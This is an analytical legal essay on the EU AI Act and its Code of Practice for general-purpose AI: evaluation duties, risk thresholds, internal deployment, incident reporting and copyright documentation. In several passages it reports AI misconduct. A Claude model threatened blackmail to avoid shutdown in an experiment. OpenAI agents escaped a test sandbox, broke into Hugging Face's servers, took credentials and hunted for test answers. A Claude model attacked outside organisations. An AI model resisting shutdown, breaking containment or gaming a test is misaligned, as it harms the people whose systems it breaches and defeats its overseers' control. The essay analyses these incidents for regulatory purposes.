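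Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, is harder to defend than Appendix 3.5. It commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

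Recital 114 mentions monitoring after release and cooperation with "relevant actors along the AI value chain". Independent researchers are not obviously part of that chain, and nothing in the Act suggests free access or limits on delaying publication. Both conditions are sensible for honest outside research and help to assess risks from a model's use. But a provider could monitor those risks in many other ways, and the Code lists eleven examples, from user feedback to rewards for people who find flaws. Industry would have had a stronger case against this measure than against the one it usually attacks.

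Ebers's objection therefore holds only in a narrower form. The Act allows outside evaluation but makes its use depend on the circumstances, while the Code makes it the default for each new frontier model. Only signatories have agreed to that default. The Commission would misapply the Act if it treated the mere absence of an outside evaluator as an infringement by Meta or another non-signatory, though it could still find that the company's internal testing was too weak.

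Whether the measure is proportionate depends partly on how many companies it covers. The chairs and vice-chairs said in their statement that they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest, but the threshold has not changed. A developer well behind the frontier has better grounds than OpenAI or Google for calling outside evaluation excessive.

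### How much risk is acceptable?

The opposite complaint, that the Code is too vague, is strongest on acceptable risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) found it unclear what the Act's duty to assess and mitigate risks means in practice, and credited the Code with turning that duty into a process. But it also noted that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

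The Code gives providers a lot of discretion. A provider may express its estimate of a risk as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", and its safety margin must be "appropriate". Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them, and both could keep their commitments if each justified its criteria well enough. The Code does not specify what justification the AI Office will consider sufficient.

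Providers must define their tiers in advance, but Measure 1.3 lets them update their frameworks and does not forbid loosening a threshold shortly before a launch. CSET therefore overstates the protection when it treats advance definition as the one real constraint, on the grounds that providers cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a release they already want to make. A provider that loosened a threshold would have to record how and why it did so and show the new version to the AI Office within five business days, and its framework must stay at least state of the art. A regulator could notice the change and object.

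The glossary also leaves unclear which standard a company must meet in a given case. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" is whatever lies beyond best practice. The recitals add that readers should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so even literal compliance might not be enough.

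Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several countries and found "insufficient operational guidance" for carrying out risk assessments, despite detailed requirements on their structure. The description fits the Code well, but the study is weak evidence because it misreads the Code's "trigger points". Measure 1.2 explains fairly plainly that these are moments a provider chooses for extra, lighter tests, but the study treats them as computing thresholds that bring legal duties into effect.

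METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has supplied some of the missing guidance by publishing a template for a safety framework that anyone may use. Its headings follow the Code closely and include risk tiers, acceptance decisions, estimated timelines and similarly safe models. The template suggests that an informed reader can work out what documents the Code requires, but it cannot show where the AI Office would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

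Part of the vagueness comes from the Act itself. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, which concentrates on transparency and copyright, reports many "inclarities, tensions and contradictions" in the rules on these models. The safety duties are even shorter, and Article 55 does not set a level of acceptable risk.

### AI agents as a test of the Code

Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the rules apply to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. They find that the Code directly addresses several of the relevant dangers. Providers must test a model with the kinds of tools and surrounding software its users are likely to have, and the Code lists collusion and failed coordination between AI systems as possible sources of risk. It also requires extensive measures against misuse, which gets little attention in the Act.

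Much of an agent's risk appears only after another company has connected the model to particular tools and deployed it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model's developer cannot foresee all of this risk. The Code requires a new model report when changes in tools or uses materially undermine the original safety case, but the developer can comply only if it learns about the changes. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that wide discretion for providers could weaken the limits on agents.

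One of its examples exposes a gap in the risk tiers. In an experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to internal emails in a simulated business. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this as a failure to respect limits on how to pursue a goal, rather than a failure of capability. However, Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities and makes propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, optional.

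Defining risk tiers by capability makes sense for biological weapons, where the main question is what a model could help someone do, but it makes less sense for loss of control. A highly capable model that reliably accepts correction may be less dangerous than a weaker one that resists it, even though capability tiers would rank it as the greater risk. The provider must still consider its other test results before deciding that a risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give them.

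### The case for leaving room

The drafters accepted some imprecision. In the third draft, they wrote that providers should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures", but also that the Code had to balance specific commitments against the ability to update quickly. Partly for this reason, they referred to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and guidance from the AI Office. They also left out key performance indicators (numerical or similar yardsticks of success) and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. Article 56(4) of the Act mentions such indicators "as appropriate", so the legislators had been ready to accept a more exact code than the drafters wrote.

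The final recitals describe finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge". According to them, other methods deserve consideration for wider adoption if a provider can show that they are more efficient and at least as safe. This reasoning is convincing for testing. If the Code had prescribed a fixed set of tests in July 2025, those tests would soon have revealed little about newer models, and a provider with a better method would still have had to run them.

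The reasoning is weaker for acceptable risk. How much risk of a mass-casualty attack a society should bear is a political judgement, and it does not go out of date when someone invents a better test. In aviation and nuclear power, public authorities set such limits instead of leaving them to each manufacturer or operator. They can do so because they have decades of data on failures. Nobody can yet estimate with comparable confidence the probability that a model will contribute to a biological attack, so a numerical limit in the Code would have looked precise without giving companies much certainty.

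A more modest remedy would be for the AI Office to publish anonymised examples of justifications that it found adequate or inadequate, which would not require amending the Act or the Code. The Office receives the model reports of every signatory with a frontier model, so it can compare how companies justify their decisions. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended ongoing guidance of this general kind and regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years. The Commission's October 2026 report on internal responsibilities was a step in that direction, but it covered a part of the chapter where companies already had a detailed safe harbour.

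## Testing and internal use before release: where the Act begins to apply

Signatories of the Code promise to manage systemic risk while they are still developing a model. The Act is much less clear about when its duties begin, because they fall on a "provider", and a company becomes one by placing a model on the market. The question was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Commission now has to decide whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside its developer could use.

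### Provisions that point in different directions

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" from the Act until a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for its first use, to a customer or for the company's own use in the EU. Article 3(63) similarly excludes research models and prototypes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

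Yet the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) extends to risks that stem from a model's *development*.

| Provision | Effect before release |
|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development |
| Article 3(63) | Keeps research models and prototypes outside the definition |
| Article 2(6) | Excludes models and systems made and used only for scientific research, with no time limit |
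| Article 52(1) | Requires notification once the provider knows that a model will cross the compute threshold |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Covers risks that stem from development |
| Recital 97 | Starts the duties at release, but treats some internal use as equivalent |
| Recital 114 | Calls for evaluations, "in particular" before the first release |

On a cautious reading, which removes most of the conflict, the duties begin at release but then cover the model's whole history. A company would not breach them while training a model, but it would be in breach from the first day of release if it had not assessed the risks that arose in training. This reading is consistent with Article 2(8) and still gives the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) a meaning. It also means that the duties never apply to a model the company does not release.

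The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's Guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the first large pre-training run, the main initial stage of training, and it remains the same model throughout its development, release and use. The Code's recitals also call for measures throughout the lifecycle, including before release. These measures specify what Article 55(1)(b) already requires for a model that a company later sells, but they would add to the Act's requirements for a model that stays inside the company, unless internal use itself brings the model under the Act.

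### Internal use under Recital 97 and the Guidelines

Recital 97 exempts a company that uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. According to Freshfields, the examples of placing a model on the market in the Commission's Guidelines are mostly ordinary forms of release, such as an app, a download or a cloud service, but they also include using a model for internal processes that are essential for a product or service or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Weil tells clients that the Act generally does not cover purely internal use if neither is the case.

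A bank that built its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans would therefore be a provider, even if no customer ever saw the model. Frontier developers are harder to classify. The Act does not define "essential", so if an unreleased model produces training data for a commercial chatbot, a supervisor could call that process essential to the service, and the developer could answer that its staff had other ways of getting the data.

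A company could also argue that the Commission's example does not follow from the recital. An exemption for harmless internal use does not prove that all other internal use counts as placing a model on the market, because Article 3(10) requires a *supply* for distribution or use on the EU market. For models with systemic risk, the Commission can point to the next sentence of Recital 97, which states that they "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That sentence supports a broad reading, but it is only a recital and does not specify which obligations are relevant.

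### Pistillo's case for covering internal deployment

Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. His *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a draft for the Cambridge Commentary, defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. This can last a few months or be permanent. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-4 available internally six months before releasing it. Pistillo pays particular attention to companies that use their strongest models to design and train the next ones.

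Pistillo finds four routes into the Act, all in Article 2(1), which defines its scope:

- The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, and Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union". A foreign developer that gave staff in its EU office access to an internal system could qualify.
- It applies to providers that place AI systems on the market in the course of a commercial activity. The EU's deforestation regulation extends a similar phrase to use in the trader's own business, and the Guidelines mention internal processes.
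- It applies to deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. European staff of an American developer could bring it within the Act by using an internal system, wherever the developer built it.
- It applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it. A developer could run a research system only in America and still be covered if it sent the results to colleagues in Europe.

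The own-use route is the strongest because the article itself mentions own use. Pistillo doubts the market route because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and almost erases the distinction between that and putting into service. He also notes that nobody yet knows how strictly courts will read "in the Union".

However, all four routes concern AI *systems*, while Chapter V imposes duties on providers of *models*. A developer whose internal system came under the Act would not automatically have to assess the model inside it for systemic risk. Pistillo discusses this as an objection. Article 2(1)(a) mentions both putting into service and placing on the market for systems, but only placing on the market for models, so using a model internally would seem to trigger no duties.

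Pistillo's main answer is that companies usually build a model into a system before they use it internally, because a model without tools and permissions can do little. When staff start using that system, he argues, the company has put it into service. Under Recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the provider puts the system into service, so the duties in Chapter V would then apply. He adds that the opposite reading gives an odd result, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

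This answer relies heavily on Recital 97. Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption that one could read into Recital 109 because a recital cannot depart from the articles, and the same rule limits how far he can rely on Recital 97. A court could accept Recital 97 as an explanation of "placing on the market", but it would then have to give that phrase nearly the meaning that Pistillo himself found strained. Under his reading, the recital's own exemption for purely internal processes would also rarely apply, since companies nearly always run those processes through a system of some kind.

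An AI company could also argue that its internal research models fall under Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems if scientific research and development is the only reason for building them and putting them into service. Pistillo thinks very few models qualify, because both the training and the use must be solely for scientific research and development, and because Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research differently.

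The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. Pistillo derives two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. Training models to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour in the laboratory would count as scientific research, as would using small models to study how neural networks work internally. Research on using chips more efficiently or on improving the training of commercial models would not.

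He admits the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, is pure science on an enormous scale, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has a broad concept of scientific research with no size limit. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, acknowledges that the Commission may choose another interpretation. A test based on purpose is no easier to apply, because a general discovery about learning can end up in the next commercial model.

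The last objection relies on the exemption in Article 2(8). Pistillo answers that the exemption covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external, so it does not apply to a system that staff already use. He leaves open how much of that period is exempt, because Article 2(8) does not specify whether planning, pre-training and later training all count as exempt development.

Pistillo concludes that the provisions are consistent. In his reading, deployment inside or outside a company triggers the Act, and a general-purpose model is covered once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. He thinks the Act does not cover purely scientific models or work before any deployment. He still calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question. That is fair, because his interpretation is coherent but a court could reject it without ignoring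 any article.

### The breaches of summer 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models escaped that environment and searched for the answers to the test.

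According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), the agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and some credentials. They also took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud platform. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents used four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

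Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how serious this was.

Anthropic also disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark model.

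The legal answer may depend on whether these models were already on the market. According to OpenAI's reports, an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI calls it a prototype that it never intended to release, and has since locked it away. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, which included copying some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI contrasts Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already available, although neither report gives its release date or mentions the EU. The Claude model's status is less clear, because Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes it only as a recent model.

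### The AI Office's first requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed on 29 August that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information, less than four weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Huxiu reports that the recipients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers. That total is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's description of the recipients as providers of the most advanced models, since the Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies in that group. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

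Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October Virkkunen described three topics: security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Act never clearly requires external evaluation, so its inclusion suggests that the Code's default on outside testing already influences what the supervisor looks for, although asking about it does not amount to demanding it.

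On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the breaches to requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had received. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents both companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Stanciuc says the two companies received the requests in October. The dates are consistent if the AI Office sent general questions in August and more specific ones later.

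Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, writes that the Commission is preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. Officials wanted to know more about the breaches and whether these had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, neither company was under formal investigation or had been found to have broken the Act.

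### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. In his view, the legislators never imagined such escapes.

An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the rules "in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

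The official's argument seems to confuse two parts of the Act. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of *systemic risk*, which helps determine which risks a provider must manage. The duties start when a model is *placed* on the market, which requires someone to supply it. OpenAI did not supply its research model to anyone. The agents acted on other companies' computers, but those companies did not receive a model to distribute or use. The comparison with a virus would fit better if the model's weights had leaked.

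The Commission could also argue that OpenAI's test was testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exclude from the Act. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI intended to keep its test inside the laboratory.

A slightly better argument rests on Recital 97. The exemption for internal use doesn't cover internal processes that affect people's rights, and the agents obtained private data. But the recital seems to concern what a company uses a model for, such as choosing whom to hire, rather than accidents. Even Pistillo's broad interpretation might not help the Commission, because he accepts that testing before any deployment is exempt, and OpenAI was testing the research model, not using it for its own work.

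OpenAI would also struggle to rely on the exemption for scientific research. A company that develops a model to advance its commercial technology fails Pistillo's purpose test, and testing that reaches other people's servers does not take place under controlled conditions. But OpenAI doesn't need that exemption if Article 2(8) already protects it.

A more promising argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic failed to assess their risks properly. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. This argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Article 2(8) exempts only activity before release, not the testing of a model already on the market. If OpenAI ran Sol with reduced safeguards in an environment that could not contain it, the AI Office can ask whether the company had assessed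 that risk as Article 55(1)(b) requires. The warnings in May would be relevant evidence, although OpenAI has not reported that Sol caused them.

The argument is weaker for the research model, because Article 55's duties apply to particular models. Providing one model does not make a company answerable under the Act for every other model it owns. The Guidelines might close this gap by letting the Commission treat the two models as one that OpenAI had already placed on the market, if both came from the same large pre-training run. OpenAI says only that the research model is comparable in scale to Sol, which does not establish whether they shared a run. The case could therefore depend on the models' shared training history, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the research model was.

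Timing creates another difficulty, because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine.

The dispute supports industry's complaint about uncertainty better than Meta's statement of 2025 did. Experienced lawyers and the supervisor disagree about whether the Act applies at all, and a company could not have found the official's distinction between testing and escape in the Guidelines. But the uncertainty comes mainly from Articles 2, 3 and 55 of the Act, and a company would face the same question if the Code did not exist.

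### Unreleased models and the duty to report incidents

The same gap affects incident reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. The likely reason is that this breach involved a released model, and future ones may not. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that Europe's rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI mainly blames. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach.

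In September, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a more recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv points out that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the lack of a report does not prove a breach of the Act. The Commission has published a reporting template and assures companies that a report is no admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The template makes reporting easier, but it cannot settle which incidents companies must report.

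A break-in at another company also fits awkwardly into the Act's definition of a serious incident, but it fits the Code's extra category for serious cybersecurity breaches much better. The incident therefore makes that category look sensible, even though it is one of the measures most open to the charge of overreach.

American law has similar gaps. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach meets all these conditions. They want such laws to focus less on release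 and give governments more information about unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

Their argument applies about equally to the EU. If only release triggers the Act's safety duties, a developer can keep its most capable model in-house indefinitely and use it with fewer safeguards than any customer would get, without those duties applying. Huxiu calls this a structural flaw in a law designed for finished models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, thinks the Act may already cover some of these models and warns companies not to assume that in-house use is out of scope. On this point the Act may be too lenient, even though critics of the Code say the EU's rules ask too much of frontier developers.

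A research exemption makes sense because researchers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to measure it, and a company that faced a fine for every bad result might test less. Arnold and Llerena recognise this danger and suggest periodic reports, minimum standards for risk assessments and anonymous or combined reporting. Article 2(8) also leaves other EU law in force, so a company can still be liable for what its tests do to other people's data or computers. But those laws mostly apply after the damage is done, whereas Article 55 is meant to make companies look for the risk beforehand.

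The Commission could publish its interpretation in the Guidelines, so that companies would at least know when it intends to act, but guidance cannot extend the Act to models that its articles do not cover. Legislators could settle the matter by naming internal use in the Act, as California did in SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A similar sentence in Article 55, with a matching exception in Article 2(8), would add to companies' duties but make it much clearer when those duties begin.

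## Documentation, training data and copyright

Article 53's duties on documentation, training data and copyright apply whether or not a model carries systemic risk, so they cover far more companies than the safety duties. Industry objects that the disclosures expose trade secrets and that the copyright measures go beyond the law. Authors, publishers and other rightsholders think the same documents give them too little information and protection.

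### What each audience receives

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities see only if they ask for it. The provider must make a smaller set of information available to companies that build on the model, and the public gets only the training summary.

The Code's transparency chapter combines the two documentation duties in a single Model Documentation Form, which marks who should receive each item. Signatories may record the same information in another way. The training summary follows a separate template, provided by the AI Office.

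| Item | AI Office, on request | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | One of eight bands | Nothing |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Nothing | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | To two significant figures | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | Nothing | One of three bands per type of content |
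| Origin of the data | Categories, and how the provider obtained and selected it | Categories | Main public datasets and most-used websites |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Description | Nothing | Nothing |

The form is fairly short, with recommended lengths for written answers adding up to about 3,000 words. Signatories also promise to keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release and to answer downstream companies' requests for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. Article 53 sets neither period, but both are ordinary ways to specify a duty to keep documents and make information available. Article 54 already sets the same ten-year period for the EU representatives of foreign providers.

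### The form compared with the Act's annexes

Most of the form comes almost directly from Annex XI of the EU AI Act, which lists the design choices and the reasons for them, the number of data points, training time, compute and energy consumption. A few items go slightly further. One is evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of its files, which the annex does not list. Another is a benchmark of the computation needed to run the model. The annex lists only "energy consumption of the model", which the drafters took to cover use as well as training. That is a reasonable reading of an unclear phrase, and Annex XI is a minimum list in any case.

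The form requires less than the Act on one point, the number of parameters. The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in the minimum information for downstream companies, but the form gives them only a band, such as 100 to 500 billion. Google Germany had asked for bands, and the drafters accepted them for downstream companies and national authorities but kept the exact figure for the AI Office.

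A signatory could argue that a band is enough for what Annex XII calls a "general description", or that Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets. But if a court read the annex literally, a company could complete the form correctly and still breach the Act. The Commission would be slow to punish this because it has found the Code adequate. A downstream company might be less willing to overlook the breach, and Article 89 gives it the right to complain.

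Downstream companies may need much more information than a parameter count. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) considers companies that build recruitment tools on someone else's language model. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, so these companies must show that their product meets strict requirements, but they have little access to the underlying model. The paper concludes that the Code leaves "significant information gaps". The table above shows an example. The description of bias measures on the form goes to the authorities, but not to the company that is responsible if its hiring tool is biased.

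A company that builds on another firm's model can ask the provider for further information it needs to comply with the Act. But it has to know what to ask for, and the provider may withhold the information to protect trade secrets. Under Article 25(4), the two companies are supposed to settle such matters in a written agreement, but this will not help a small software firm much when it negotiates with OpenAI or Google.

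### Trade secrets and security

The trade-secret objection has a sound commercial basis. Maienza observes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it, not in the source code. A rival would learn a great deal from a candidly completed form, which requires the developer to describe the training process, including the main stages, techniques and assumptions, and to explain how and why it made its key design choices.

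Point 2(b) of the Act's Annex XI already requires this information, though. The Code's drafters only decided how much detail to request and who should see it, and they kept details of the training process from both the public and downstream companies. For this form, then, Google's general worry about exposing trade secrets is mostly an objection to the Act.

The authorities also face limits on what they can demand. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. The confidentiality rules in *Article 78*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allow authorities to request only "strictly necessary" data. Authorities must also protect trade secrets, secure the data against attack and delete it when they no longer need it. The Code applies the "strictly necessary"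 test to each item on the form. Gil Gasiola points out that the Code also makes national authorities send their requests through the AI Office, so a provider does not have to deal with 27 countries separately.

These protections have gaps. Article 91 also allows the Commission to request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, so developers may have to disclose more than the form covers. Article 78 allows it to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality arrangement. Hackers could also steal the information despite the legal duty of secrecy. That risk is reduced for most providers because they keep the completed form themselves until the AI Office requests it. The Office therefore does not collect every developer's training methods, although signatories with the most advanced models send it safety reports automatically.

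Under the AI Act, a company can withhold trade secrets from the public but not from the AI Office. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78, on confidentiality, sets too high a threshold for regulators and that a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. The Act's wording does not support this. Article 78 limits the authorities to requesting what is "strictly necessary", but once the Commission has made a valid request, Article 91 obliges the provider to answer it. Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets, and the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete reply.

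### The public summary of training data

The training summary has a firmer legal basis than the form because Article 53(1)(d) itself requires providers to follow the AI Office's template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) makes the same distinction between the template and the voluntary Code. According to Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and should respect trade secrets while helping copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

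The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) balances these aims by requiring different amounts of detail for different sources:

| Source of training data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Content licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any licences, and for which types of content |
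| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it scraped | Its crawlers, their behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site and a list of the main domains |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | The names of those on the market, and information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. For scraped websites, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

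Google Germany complained in its paper that the second draft and the planned template would reveal details of data licensing agreements and datasets. The final template does not require a provider to name its licensors or disclose how it mixed its sources. Its size bands are very broad, and the middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range.

The list of domains is the part most easily criticised as excessive. Recital 107 suggests naming the main datasets and giving a "narrative explanation" of other sources, and a list of perhaps a million web addresses is not a narrative. But the recital gives this only as an example, and the article leaves the template to the AI Office. A newspaper also cannot enforce its rights against a developer if it does not know that the developer scraped its site. The list is therefore best seen as specifying what "sufficiently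 detailed" means.

The list of domains will still disappoint many rightsholders. If a crawler collected text from ten million domains, nine million of them would not appear. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell the owners of unlisted sites on request whether their content was used. The list also leaves out domains whose content the provider obtained through a public dataset. A developer that relied on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, would name the archive and explain in general terms how it selected material from it.

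*AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the result as transparency in aggregate rather than in detail. A coalition of creators had asked for more, saying that the template must enable "effective exercise and enforcement of copyright" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions*, 2025). The Commission answers that a list of individual works would go beyond the Act, which requires only a summary.

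The Commission is right about the wording. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that a European Parliament report now calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. Requiring such a list would take new legislation, because nobody could fairly call it a summary. Recital 108 also rules out work-by-work checks by the AI Office, so a rightsholder who suspects infringement has to sue the developer, using the summary as a starting point.

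### The copyright policy compared with the Code's measures

Developers copy works when they collect and process training data, and EU law normally requires permission for copying. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out, or "reserved" the rights, in an appropriate way. For online content, the opt-out can be a machine-readable signal.

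Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, "in particular" by identifying and respecting these opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. The Code's copyright chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out what the policy should contain. Its commitments changed between the third draft and the final version, in the last four months of drafting.

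| Subject | Third draft | Final Code | Classification of the final measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paywalls and other access controls | Do not circumvent | Do not circumvent | Specification |
| Sites that infringe on a commercial scale | Reasonable efforts to exclude | Exclude those recognised by courts or authorities | Specification |
| Opt-outs in robots.txt | Follow | Follow | Specification |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | Best efforts to follow | Follow those that meet set criteria | Specification, but vague |
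| Data scraped by third parties | Reasonable efforts to check | No commitment | None |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable efforts to prevent repeated infringement | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards | Arguable |
| Complaints | Provide a mechanism | Provide a mechanism and act on complaints | Arguable, close to addition |

Robots.txt is a file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers may visit. Following it is an obvious way to respect an opt-out. The ban on circumventing paywalls also has a clear basis, because the mining exception depends on lawful access.

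CCIA Europe said in July 2025 that the copyright chapter had become worse, and from industry's point of view the comparison partly confirms this. The drafters removed the softening words "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts" from three commitments. But only one of the three measures that CCIA Europe said were outside the Act's remit is a strong example.

The complaint about vague processes for new opt-outs is about uncertainty. A signatory must follow protocols that are "state-of-the-art", technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed through an inclusive process". No company can apply that test confidently by itself. But the Act's reference to state-of-the-art technologies does require following new kinds of opt-out, so the problem is how the test is worded, not that it covers them.

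The passage on search engines "encourages" companies that run them to make sure that opting out of AI training does not hurt a website in their search index, but it does not commit them to this. The drafters narrowed the passage after the third draft, which had covered a site's "findability" more broadly.

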